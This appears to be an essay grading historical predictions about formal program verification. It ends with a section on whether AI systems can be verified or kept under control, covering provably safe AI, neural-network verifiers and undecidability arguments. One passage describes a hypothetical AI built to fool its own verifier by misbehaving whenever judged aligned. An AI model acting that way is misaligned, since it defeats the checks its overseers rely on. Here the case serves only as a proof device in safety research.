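| Hoare, 1969: proofs of program, compiler and hardware will leave only the electronics in doubt | None | Partly held |
| Dijkstra, 1972: large systems will be nearly free of bugs and cost a few percent as much | Before 1980 | Failed |
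| Advocates, 1970s: unreliability will severely limit the size of software | None | Failed |
| Promoters of the VIPER processor, late 1980s: the chip comes with a proof that it meets its specification | Already true when made | Failed |
| Brian Oakley, 1987: formal methods will revolutionise the writing of software | None | Undecided |
| Verified Software challenge, 2005: a theory, a set of tools and a collection of verified programs | 2020 | Partly held |

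In 1969 Hoare wrote that once people had proved a program, its compiler and its computer correct, they could predict results with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Researchers at the Texas company Computational Logic linked such proofs for a small experimental system in 1989, but nobody has done this for an ordinary commercial computer. Hoare was right that proofs would justify great confidence, but gaps in a specification limit that confidence too. One of the bugs that escaped Intel's proofs for the Core i7 came from an incomplete specification, and the electronics worked as designed.

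Dijkstra described a far bolder vision in his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*. He said that "well before the seventies have run to completion", programmers would be able to build the hardest systems of 1972 with a few percent of the usual labour, and that these systems would be "virtually free of bugs". He expected the two improvements to go together, because programmers who made no errors would not spend time removing them.

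He thought this would happen if programmers restricted themselves to programs they could fully understand and developed each program together with its proof. He also thought that, with good abstractions, the effort of programming could grow in proportion to a program's length rather than with the square of it.

Dijkstra called this only "one of the possible futures", but he also told his audience to prepare for the shock and gave a date and a rough figure. As a forecast it failed, and in 1978 Gerhart was still looking forward to proofs of programs a few hundred lines long.

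In 2015 Daniel Matichuk and colleagues measured thousands of lemmas from seL4 and other Isabelle projects, and found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proved. Abstraction had therefore not kept proof length proportional to statement size. This doesn't refute Dijkstra, whose remark about the square was about the effort of understanding a program.

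### A claim that went further than the proof

In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed a small microprocessor called VIPER for systems where a failure could kill. Its promoters advertised it as a commercial chip with a formal specification and a proof that the chip met that specification.

The designers described the processor at several levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates. Avra Cohn of Cambridge used the proof assistant HOL to prove that the top two levels agreed, and completed part of a proof for the next level down. The laboratory's engineers had checked the gates against the levels above by simulation and other methods, but nobody had formally proved that they agreed. In 1989 Cohn warned, much as Fetzer had, that such proofs concern only a model of the chip.

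Charter Technologies, which had bought a licence to sell VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, accusing it of exaggerating what had been proved. Charter went into liquidation before the case reached court, so no judge had to decide what counts as a proof. Cohn's theorems were not in dispute, but they did not cover the whole design, and a customer who read the advertisement would reasonably have thought they did.

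### How software became reliable without proof

Brian Oakley directed the Alvey programme, a British government scheme that funded computing research. In 1987 he predicted that widespread use of formal methods would bring economic benefits "on a par with" those of the previous century's revolution in civil engineering. He gave no date, so the forecast is technically Undecided. Bowen quoted it in 2025 under the heading "Predictions dangerous".

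Hoare had been just as hopeful. In a 1995 paper he wrote that researchers in formal methods, "and I was the most mistaken among them", had predicted ten years earlier that programmers would gratefully welcome the methods as programs became larger and more critical. Programs had since outgrown what the methods could comfortably handle, he wrote, and there had been many failures, but nearly all came from bad management or from misunderstanding what the customer needed.

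In his 1996 paper, Hoare recalled that in the 1970s it had seemed reasonable for advocates of verification to expect that errors would severely limit the size of software. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges depended on tens of millions of lines of code, which programmers changed thousands of times a year, and the telephone network had become more reliable. Hoare also cited research in which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie attributed only about ten of several thousand computer-related deaths to software errors.

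Hoare found several reasons for this success. Managers made designers defend their decisions before experienced colleagues. Testing removed bugs, but he thought it mattered more as a check on the methods and people that produced the code. Programmers also built in large safety margins by checking for situations that should never arise and writing programs that searched a system's records for suspicious entries and reset them. In some systems, these programs increased the average time between crashes from hours to months. He noted that a telephone exchange can tolerate losing an occasional record this way, but an air-traffic control system cannot.

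Hoare's most surprising suggestion was that debugging works because there are two kinds of error. A few cause failures right away, so programmers can fix them, and the rest hardly ever cause failures. Otherwise, fixing errors one at a time ought to be as hopeless as fighting mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite.

He supported this with a rough calculation. Suppose customers of a mature system report 100 new errors a year, and programmers estimate that a typical one would occur only once in 5,000 years. The code must then contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 such errors. Correcting every reported error for a thousand years would remove 100,000 of them, or a fifth of the total. Hoare concluded that beyond a certain point, both the supplier and the customer are better off leaving the errors alone.

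Hoare called his distinction between two kinds of error a conjecture and wanted researchers to test it. His paper barely mentions the people who operate computer systems. Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) points out that Hoare's paper uses "operator" only before "error". If operators notice trouble and work around it, some of the reliability that Hoare credited to software was due to them.

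Hoare still saw value in research on proof, from which programmers had learned to avoid tangled jumps, declare types and hide the internal details of each part of a program. He suggested that formal methods would be better used on small critical parts, such as the code that coordinates several processes, where timing errors can go unnoticed for years. He thought model checking might already be good enough to find some of these errors. Amazon's 35-step bug was a similar kind of error.

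### The return of optimism

Hoare's calculation assumes that errors turn up by chance, but an attacker who discovers an error that normally occurs once in 5,000 years can trigger it every day. In his 2009 retrospective, Hoare wrote that hackers had finally made the software industry interested in verification, which nobody had predicted. Researchers had expected a fatal accident to create that interest. But when a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, managers responded with more tests. This was reasonable, since a test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the error. Hackers, however, look for weaknesses that no reasonable set of tests would reach.

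In the retrospective, Hoare also recalled that in 1968 he had not expected industry to use his research widely until after he retired, and said that this had proved correct when he retired in 1999. His recollection may be accurate, but he published it 40 years later, so it can't count as a successful prediction. It is also hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm he confessed to in 1995, unless he became more optimistic in between. He had expected testing to become less effective as programs grew, and later said he had got this "spectacularly wrong".

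By then Hoare had made another forecast. In 2005 he and Jayadev Misra of the University of Texas proposed a 15-year international project on verified software. Researchers would develop a comprehensive theory of programming, build a coherent set of tools that could handle large programs, and assemble a collection of verified programs to replace unverified ones.

By 2020 researchers had come closest to the third goal. People were using seL4 and CompCert, and verified cryptographic code had replaced unverified code in Firefox, although nearly all other software remained unverified. The tools were much better, but they did not work well together. A proof in Isabelle was little use to somebody working in Coq, and neither tool could directly check a model written in TLA+. Researchers had many theories, each suited to particular kinds of program, instead of one comprehensive theory. Hoare had already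 described this variety in 2009 and regarded it as progress.

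## Were the critics wrong, or did the goal change?

The 1979 critique of program proofs looked strong in the early 1990s and weak in 2010, and most verdicts since then have been mixed. Opinion shifted partly because verification improved and partly because people judged the paper against different goals. In 2010, two of its authors also restated what they had predicted.

Maarten van Emden, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, took the critics' side in *Rhetoric versus modernism in computing*, an editorial from 1992 or later. He wrote that projects on automatic proof had started more than twenty years earlier and had not had "any impact on the way software is built". He thought code inspections had done more good, though he did not conclude that such proofs were impossible. In an inspection, programmers first revise their code, without running it, until they are confident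 in it. Then a few colleagues meet, and one of them explains the code piece by piece while everybody looks for errors. Leonard Zettel, one of the 1979 correspondents, had similarly expected programmers to make progress by reading good programs, writing in the pages that carried Lamport's *Letter to the Editor*.

Van Emden was close to right about software at the time, although a model checker found errors in the Futurebus+ hardware standard in 1992. His evidence for inspections came from comparisons with ordinary testing, so it doesn't show that inspections work better than proofs. He also shared the critics' assumption that a responsible engineer "will need to understand the proof" before relying on it.

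### The exchange of 2010

By January 2010, Moshe Vardi, who worked on verification himself, was editor in chief of the magazine that had published the critique. He wrote in *More Debate, Please!* that the article had "proven to be rather misguided". He complained that the critics had not cited Amir Pnueli's 1977 paper on temporal logic, which led to model checking and contributed to two Turing Awards. He thought the magazine had been right to publish the critique but should have printed an opposing article beside it.

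De Millo and Lipton took offence. On 11 January, Lipton (2010) posted a draft of their reply in *Why Do We Need Cyber-Security?* The draft was mostly about Vardi's conduct as an editor. Lipton himself also argued that nobody had proved complex systems of hardware and software correct in 1976, and that nobody had done so by 2010. He expected to be right for another 30 years, and asked why attackers broke into systems every day if he was wrong.

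Readers pointed out that "secure" has no general formal definition, and that many attacks exploit errors that tools had been able to detect automatically for a decade. Companies often didn't run the tools. The break-ins therefore show that few people verified their software, but they are poor evidence that it couldn't be verified.

In the printed version of *Too Much Debate?* in Communications of the ACM, De Millo and Lipton stood by two "major predictions". The first was that human-written proofs of real systems would not work, because they lack the social processes that give people confidence in mathematical proofs. The two added that there were still no human proofs of real systems. The second prediction was that formally specifying real systems would remain "impossibly difficult". They asked where the formal specifications were for Windows 7 and thousands of iPhone apps.

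They also answered the complaint about Pnueli by noting that a conference had accepted the 1977 version of their paper in 1976, before his paper appeared. That answers the complaint for the 1977 version, but the magazine received the 1979 version in October 1978, about a year after Pnueli's paper. However, Vardi himself had written that few people had noticed Pnueli's paper by 1979.

Vardi apologised for any slight and said he would feel complimented if somebody bothered to disagree with a paper of his after 30 years. He listed more prizes for verification research. He declined to argue about the merits but invited De Millo and Lipton to write a new article, which he would print with a reply.

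Prizes were weak evidence against the 1979 paper because they show only that computer scientists admired the research. The two Turing Awards he relied on were also for temporal logic and model checking, which are usually used to prove particular properties instead of full correctness. Neither side mentioned two much better pieces of evidence that were already available, the seL4 team's proof, finished in July 2009, and Leroy's account of CompCert, published the same year.

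### What the restatement left out

The two predictions of 2010 are narrower than the paper they were supposed to summarise:

| Subject | 1979 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Which proofs | Verifications "no matter how obtained" | "Human-written proofs" |
| Automatic verifiers | "Out of the question" | Not mentioned |
| Large proofs made from small ones | No reason to believe in them | Not mentioned |
| Proofs of changed programs | No reason to think the old proof would help | Not mentioned |
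| Specifications | Immense, unstable and incomplete | "Impossibly difficult" to write |

The word "human-written" makes the first prediction hard to grade. People wrote the 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, so on one reading De Millo and Lipton were already wrong when they published the letter. If they meant a proof that people both write and check without a machine, seL4 doesn't count and the prediction has held, but it concerns a method that hardly anybody still proposes for large programs. De Millo and colleagues had ruled out this narrow reading in 1979 with the phrase "no matter how obtained".

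The missing claims were among the paper's boldest, and by 2010 several looked wrong. CompCert's proof was made up of smaller proofs, and in 2003 Astrée had automatically analysed Airbus software, but only for certain kinds of error.

The 2010 wording about specifications is stronger than the original in one respect. The 1979 paper mostly describes specifications as long, peculiar and always changing, which makes them expensive. It calls only some of them impossible to write, such as the conditions under which certain numerical methods work. Windows 7 has no formal specification, but this doesn't show whether writing one was impossible or just expensive, because Microsoft may have thought it wasn't worth the money.

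A good deal of the prediction is still true. *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Galois, a company that sells formal methods, calls most systems "very un-specifiable". Galois points out that developers do have informal specifications, including manuals, slide decks and the running system itself. People may treat whatever an old system does as correct, in which case any change violates the specification.

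De Millo and Lipton could instead have defended a milder claim from the 1979 abstract. It states that verifications will not play "the same key role" in software engineering that proofs play in mathematics, and that the process is "difficult to justify and manage". Vardi quoted the second phrase in his editorial but judged the paper mainly on its much stronger conclusion that verification was futile.

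### Did researchers quietly take the critics' advice?

De Millo and Lipton also suggested that verification researchers had realised their mistake and used the 1979 arguments, without credit, "as a roadmap to reorient" their work. Their evidence was that verification papers from 1979 to 1990 hardly ever cited the critique. The lack of citations is consistent with secret borrowing, but also with researchers having ignored the critique or thought it wrong.

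The letter's phrase "stony silence" is an exaggeration too. Maurer had published his seventeen-point rebuttal. Dijkstra had circulated a reply to the 1977 version, wondering whether the authors' attachment to the programming language APL explained the paper's "venom".

The roadmap theory also fits poorly with the history of model checking. Clarke was an expert in handwritten proofs and had his own reasons to doubt them. In 1979 the critics advised reusing general structures, having colleagues examine one another's code and aiming for reliability, but they did not suggest proving one property at a time. They also imagined that the message "NOT VERIFIED" would give programmers nothing to work with, whereas a model checker returns an execution that violates the property.

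The theory is more plausible for the shared libraries of proof assistants, which expose proofs to a community. But when Asperti and colleagues recommended such collaboration in 2009, they discussed the critique openly.

Many researchers did lower their ambitions, whether or not the critique was the cause. In the comments on his 2010 post, Lipton said that the goal in the 1970s had been to verify real systems completely, and that nobody then aimed merely to find errors or prove special safety properties. McCarthy's 1978 text, *Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education*, partly supports Lipton's account. McCarthy wanted people to verify programs "instead of" debugging them, although he admitted that this was not yet possible for large practical programs.

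In *Tales from Verification History* (2010), the verification researcher Alastair Donaldson agreed that the goal had changed, and he described two changes. Researchers had stopped trying to specify whole programs and instead checked assertions, such as that a value stays within a range or that two flags are never both true. They also expected a tool to explain why a check failed. A programmer who has fixed 20 bugs found by a verifier has a reason to trust it when it then reports "VERIFIED". Donaldson added that he sometimes ran to tell his colleagues about a surprising counterexample, as the critics had said mathematicians do with a proof.

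This describes much of the field well, but some researchers kept the original goal. Hoare and Misra called for a collection of verified programs in 2005. Leroy published a correctness proof for a compiler, and months later Donaldson wrote that nobody could formalise the requirements of a large application such as a compiler.

Both answers are partly right. Microsoft's driver checker and Astrée cannot refute a claim about complete correctness, because they weren't designed to prove it. The seL4 and CompCert projects did set out to prove it, within stated assumptions, so they count against the 1979 claim even if every other project had changed its goal.

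Other commenters gave different reasons for the change. Paul Beame commented on Lipton's 2010 post that the critique had influenced the field, but that researchers succeeded because they started with simple cases such as finite-state systems. In 2019 a reader told Lipton that he had missed the mark "mostly because the mark moved". The reader said that theorems about the difficulty of verification had led researchers to look for easier ways to find bugs. Neither offered evidence to distinguish between these causes.

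### Verdicts since 2010

In 2019 Harry Lewis of Harvard told Lipton that he planned to include the critique in an anthology of classic computer science papers. A colleague had objected to its "polemical overreach". Lewis defended the paper by observing that verification was common for hardware but "still a rarity" for large software systems. Lipton said he had mixed feelings about the paper but thought its main points were still relevant.

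Two years later De Millo and Lipton discussed the paper online, with Lewis as moderator. Bill (2021), in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*, noted that all three agreed, so it wasn't a debate. One of their arguments was that large programs had grown from 100,000 lines of code in 1979 to millions. When an audience member listed the field's Turing Awards, De Millo replied that prizes are a poor measure of success.

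One reader of Bill's post asked why anyone would consult three people from outside the field. Another said that mathematics had become more like program verification since 1979, because mathematicians had begun to check difficult theorems by computer, the reverse of what the critics would have expected. That reader still thought proofs would have a limited role in software, because specifying a program is usually much harder than stating a theorem.

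Vardi softened his verdict in a later column for Communications of the ACM. He accepted that the critics had been right about proofs needing a social process, and wrote that people using a proof assistant such as Isabelle need to apply that process only to the small logical core. He also described verification as a business decision that makes more sense for an operating-system kernel than for a dating app. This is close to the 1979 abstract's phrase "difficult to justify and manage".

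In 2019, Crocker and another mailing-list contributor had reached a similar view of unreadable proofs. The other contributor agreed with the critics that nobody can follow a formal proof of a program, but didn't think this mattered much.

The paper still draws replies. Paulson revisited it in a blog post in March 2025, and Ivan Gavran reviewed its arguments in August 2026. According to *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Aktagon Signals' machine-written summary of Gavran's article, he thought the critics' best point was that reliability also depends on cost, peer review and several layers of defence. He found their pessimism about automation plausible for 1979 but increasingly out of date.

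He rejected their warning that programmers would become careless after a proof. He also thought it had never mattered much whether people write a specification independently of the program, but he dismissed that concern too quickly. In one Core i7 bug, the circuit and its specification agreed because they had inherited the same mistake.

### The sceptics' predictions, graded

The table grades all the sceptics by the same rule, as of October 2026.

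| Sceptic | Prediction | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 critics | Nobody can verify a real system | Failed | seL4 and CompCert |
| 1979 critics | No verifier will manage without human help | Partly held | Automatic for some properties; people guided the seL4 proof |
| 1979 critics | A verifier will never pass a real program | Failed | Cryptographic code in Firefox |
| 1979 critics | Large proofs will not be sums of small ones | Failed | CompCert's 14 passes |
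| 1979 critics | A proof will not carry over to a changed program | Failed | Small seL4 changes, re-verified in days |
| 1979 critics | No community will form around verifications | Failed | Shared proof libraries |
| 1979 critics | Verification will not affect anyone's confidence | Failed | Intel replaced tests with proofs for the Core i7 cluster |
| 1979 critics | Real specifications will be huge and unstable | Partly held | Often true, but not of standard cryptography |
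| 1979 critics | Programs made tidy for verification will fail worse | Undecided | No controlled comparison |
| 1979 critics | Proofs will not matter to software as they do to mathematics | Held | Full proofs cover far less than 1 percent of software |
| Abramson, 1979 | No major Euclid program will ever be verified | Undecided | Evidence missing |
| Turner, 1979 | The automatic verifier will become a historical curiosity | Failed | Microsoft's driver checker |
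| Smith, 1985 | A proven program may not do what users intend | Held | Incomplete specification for the Core i7 |
| Parnas (1985) | Nobody can prove even a small part of the missile-shield software | Undecided | Nobody built the shield |
| Parnas, 1985 | Twenty years of research will not make the shield possible | Held | No such shield by 2005 |
| Fetzer, 1988 | No proof can completely guarantee a physical machine | Held | Electrical faults in Intel 386 chips |
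| Flame Bait, 1990 | Probably nobody can write a program prover | Failed | Dafny and F* |
| People Crocker met | The halting problem rules out correctness proofs | Failed | Every program with a proof |
| Unnamed doubters, 1980s | Model checking cannot work well in practice | Undecided | No exact wording |
| Harrison, 1999 | Automatic methods soon reach their limits on many real systems | Held | Intel still reported the problem in 2015 |
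| Gutmann, 2000 | Proofs down to machine code are unlikely to be practical | Failed | seL4's compiled code |
| De Millo and Lipton, 2010 | Human-written proofs of real systems will not work | Undecided | "Human-written" has two readings |
| De Millo and Lipton, 2010 | Specifying real systems will stay impossibly difficult | Partly held | seL4 has a specification, but most systems don't |
| Donaldson, 2010 | Nobody can specify a whole compiler or word processor | Partly held | CompCert refutes the half about compilers |
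| Lipton, 2010 | Complex systems will still be unproved in another 30 years | Undecided | The deadline is 2040 |

Looking for what the failed arguments had in common is more useful than counting the grades, which would not mean much because ten rows come from one paper and several of those claims depend on each other.

### Why some claims failed and others survived

Some critics assumed that people must read a proof to believe it. Proof assistants removed that need without making proofs more readable. This undermined the claims that nobody could verify a real system and that verification would not affect anyone's confidence.

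Turner, Flame Bait and Gutmann judged what would ever be possible by the tools they knew. The 1979 critics did the same when they argued that there would probably never be many proofs of real cheque-printing Cobol programs because nobody had yet produced one. Harrison also based his claim on existing tools, but his claim held because he said only that "many" systems would exceed their capacity.

A third mistake was to treat the hardest cases as typical. Every tool fails on some programs, and some one-line changes break a program, but other programs and changes are much easier to handle.

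None of these assumptions explains the prediction that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED". The critics correctly expected real programs to contain errors. They overlooked that a failed proof could help people find and fix them, as the seL4 team did with 144 defects.

The critics' claims that survived are mostly about specifications, effort and the physical world. Their objection that software keeps changing survives only as a claim about effort, since one small change to seL4 took about a person-year to re-verify.

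Wording explains part of this pattern, because a claim that says "never" is much easier to refute than one that says "may". The subject of the prediction also seems to matter. De Millo and Lipton's statement that specification would stay "impossibly difficult" was as strong as anything in the 1979 paper, yet 16 years after they made it, it still describes most software fairly well.

The critics' claims about how much work proofs take are now less secure than their claims about specifications. Lean (2026), published on the Lean proof assistant's website, describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used the language model Claude to help verify part of Move, a language for blockchain programs. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies. The proof ran to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an untested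 estimate of five to six months without AI.

Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that AI agents studied three existing programs, wrote specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human work. They also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. These results are evidence against the critics' pessimism about automation, but we can't tell from the number of theorems how much of each program they cover, or whether the agents chose the properties that matter.

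In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects the difficulty to move from proof to specification as automation improves. He also thinks writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. If he is right, the critics' objection about specifications will remain true, but the problem it describes will prevent fewer projects.

### Did the critique delay its own refutation?

A prediction of failure can help make itself true if it persuades people not to try. According to Bill, one point made in the 2021 discussion was that the 1979 paper had reduced funding for verification and discouraged students from entering the field. An Illinois professor who had written a 120-page survey of the field commented angrily that the paper had caused many people to lose their jobs. Bill replied that the paper's prediction may have been self-fulfilling.

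The evidence for this is thin. Nobody in the discussion gave a figure or named a grant lost because of the paper. Both sides also have a reason to believe the story, since it makes the critics seem more important and gives researchers an explanation for slow progress. De Millo recommended Donald MacKenzie's history of the field, *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), but Bill's account takes no funding figures from it. Vardi remembered that the paper made many computer scientists think verification was futile. He read it as a graduate student and said it affected him deeply, but he still went into the field.

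Funding continued in some places. In *50 years of proof assistants*, Paulson (2025) recalls that he got a grant to develop Isabelle and started work in earnest in 1986. His Cambridge colleague Mike Gordon attracted a group of PhD students who worked on verification. But this was one British university, and American funders may have behaved differently.

Industry also had little interest in formal verification for the critics to destroy. A retrospective in Communications of the ACM on the "Proof of Correctness Wars" describes "total disinterest" among working programmers before the critics presented their paper in 1977.

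Chip verification offers a rough comparison, because the critique was about programs. Chip makers worked with finite circuits and clearer specifications, and their mistakes were expensive, yet Intel didn't rely mainly on proofs for a large part of a processor until the late 2000s. Verified software also had to wait for faster computers and better proof assistants, and the seL4 project alone spent nine person-years on general tools and libraries. These obstacles would probably have caused most of the delay even without the critics' paper. The paper may have added some years, but showing how many would require grant records and student numbers that nobody in the dispute has produced.

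## What does this record teach about pessimism over verifying AI systems?

Suppose a company installs an AI agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. One part of the product is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called parameters. A computer adjusted those numbers until the network's outputs fitted the training examples, and nobody can say what each number is for. The rest is conventional software, such as the operating system and the program that blocks any refund larger than the original payment. People wrote that software line by line, and they can write specifications for it.

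The software around an AI model may be verifiable even if the model is not. The integrity proof for the seL4 kernel shows that a program running on the kernel cannot change data it has no authority to change. This would hold for a program containing a neural network, without anyone having to analyze the network. The model could still send a customer dangerous advice, because it is allowed to send messages. Large models also normally run on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code and no such proof.

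Most of the current dispute is about the model, or about what happens in the world once the model acts.

### What the optimists propose

The boldest claim comes from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), who argued in *Provably safe systems* that the only way to guarantee control of very powerful AI is to build it so that it provably meets requirements set by people. They wrote that "physical, digital, and social systems" can be precisely modelled as formal systems, and that even an AI nobody understands can be made to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. They pointed out that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.

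In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of approaches that combine a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. They thought that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their system is safe.

In one example of how the parts fit together, a neural network sets every minute how much water to pump into a tank 100 centimetres deep.

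1. The world model states that rain adds at most 2 centimetres a minute and that a drain can remove 2.
2. The specification states that the level never exceeds 100.
3. A small conventional program checks each proposal. It allows the network to pump if the present level plus the pumped water is at most 100, and otherwise it pumps nothing.

If the rain adds no more than the drain removes, a tank level that starts at or below 100 stays there. This proof holds whatever the network proposes and however large the network is. But if a storm adds 4 centimetres a minute, more than the proof assumes, the tank can overflow even though every step of the proof is correct.

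Tegmark has also suggested replacing the network with a program. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he described an automatic method that turned a network trained to add numbers into a Python program that did the same job. His group then translated the program into Dafny and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the network's training data. He called this a toy example. The method works only if the network has learned something that a short program can express, and people already had both a program and a specification for addition.

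Some people who support formal verification think its advocates promise too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) wanted it to be part of a varied research portfolio, but said that many papers on its use for AI safety substantially over-claim.

### Is checking a neural network too hard?

In a common kind of neural network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds them up, and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. Which neurons will output 0 isn't known in advance, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, like SAT. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that a related task, in which AI systems check the meaning of their own work, is intractable even in simplified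 forms because these are NP-complete.

These results concern worst cases, and verifiers often avoid checking the patterns one by one. For example, a network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive, and the second outputs −x when x is negative; otherwise each outputs 0. The network adds the two outputs, and the specification is that the sum never exceeds 1.2.

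1. A tool that uses only ranges finds that each neuron outputs between 0 and 1. The sum could apparently reach 2, so the proof fails.
2. A better tool uses straight lines. The first neuron never outputs more than (1 + x)/2, and the second never more than (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these limits, x cancels and leaves 1, so the specification holds.
3. If the lines are too loose, the tool can split the problem. For x ≥ 0 the second neuron outputs 0, and for x < 0 the first one does. Either way the sum is at most 1.

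The best current tools combine straight-line limits with splitting, and run the calculations on graphics chips. Katz's group had tested its own tool on 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Those checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 problems about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Faster hardware explains some of the gain.

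In the competition's main track, the best tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. It solved all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But many of the problems involved much smaller networks or tiny changes to a single input. The problem set on vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, used networks with at most 76,000 parameters.

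A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The same tool settled only 123 of the 200 transformer problems, although those networks were about 2,000 times smaller than the image classifier. Another tool reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track, and the set's designers had removed most of the false properties that could expose a mistake. Size still matters for language models. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as the largest network in the competition.

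The closest historical counterpart to the problem of verifying AI systems is state explosion in model checking. No tool can avoid it in the worst case, but tools succeeded on many real designs by exploiting their regular features. Neural network verification has already had similar success on small networks, but it is unknown whether large language models have features that a verifier could exploit.

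Some problems in a hard class are easy to solve. The competition's organisers turned 100 random SAT formulas into neural networks, and four tools got every answer right. This is weak evidence about realistic networks, because the formulas had at most 100 variables, which is tiny by the standards of SAT solvers.

### What the proofs about networks are proofs of

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reported that most work until then concerned the robustness of image classifiers. The 2026 competition also covered power grids, aircraft maintenance and malware, but robustness was still common. A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same answer for every picture close to a given picture. It doesn't show that the answer is right for other pictures, because nobody has a formal specification of what a cat or a stop sign looks like.

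The gap is wider for language. One set of problems tests whether a classifier can reliably recognise messages of a certain kind, such as users asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these lists and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside it. The best tool proved that it does for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

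The logic of a proof here is sound, and it covers infinitely many lists of numbers, but the box containing those lists is only a rough stand-in for "sentences that mean the same thing". A paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a counterexample may be a list that no sentence produces. Nobody verified the language model that turns sentences into numbers, which is far larger than the classifier, with its 128 neurons in the middle layer.

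Network verifiers can also be wrong. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its results, so the verifier's result and the network's actual behavior may differ near a boundary. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants do.

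### Does undecidability rule out aligned AI?

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proves that no program can determine, for every AI system, whether its outputs will always satisfy a given test of good behaviour. If such a verifier existed, a programmer could force it to give a wrong verdict by writing an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned".

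They recommended building AI from parts proven to have the property, combined in ways that preserve it, instead of giving up or trying to judge an arbitrary finished system.

If a network always finishes its calculation, whether all its outputs pass a given test is decidable in principle, because one could try every input. Doing so is impractical even for small colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each takes 24,576 bits, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. Melo and colleagues therefore proposed checking each output as it appears and replacing any that fails with a safe default. They would also limit the number of steps an agent can take, since one that calls a model repeatedly may never finish. They admitted that the main difficulty is writing the test.

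In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) thinks this retreat to finite systems fails for a general AI that rewrites itself. He accepts that a fixed, finite system can be checked at one moment, though the check may take impossibly long. But he argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether an AI will still be safe after its next modification. He adds that having a second AI supervise the first cannot solve the problem, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

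The historical counterpart to this argument is the failed claim that the halting problem rules out correctness proofs. A verifier can reject any modification without a valid proof, so it doesn't have to judge every possible modification. The seL4 developers do something similar when a server re-checks their proofs after each change. The checker can also be much simpler than the system that produced the proof, as CompCert's register checker is, so verification need not require a chain of ever more capable supervisors.

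Gumbau Mezquita counts methods of this kind as sacrifices because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. He is right that they have a drawback, since such a checker will reject some safe changes. Whether an AI company would accept such restrictions is a practical question outside the scope of his theorems.

Undecidability does leave one serious doubt, which is whether any system that people can prove aligned will be capable enough to be worth building. Melo and colleagues showed that infinitely many systems can be proved aligned, but this doesn't establish that any of them is that capable.

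*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes an older, looser version of this pessimism, the intuition that people will probably never be able to prove anything non-trivial about "extremely complex" systems. This resembles the 1979 prediction that nobody could verify a system big enough for real work. That prediction failed, and Astrée proved a non-trivial property of a large flight-control program. But "extremely complex" has no agreed limit, so nobody can test the quoted intuition properly.

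### Harm, bodies and machines

The most detailed practical criticism is Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). Dickson accepts that proofs about ordinary code are useful. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But the proof covered only the program, not the rest of the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

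Tegmark and Omohundro hoped for DNA synthesis machines with a proof that they cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson argues that such a proof would need a formal definition of harm and an accurate simulation of what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. The simulation would also need starting data. Google researchers took years to map a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 billion terabytes.

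Other harms are hard even to define. A true photograph can mislead when presented out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know who will repeat an answer or where.

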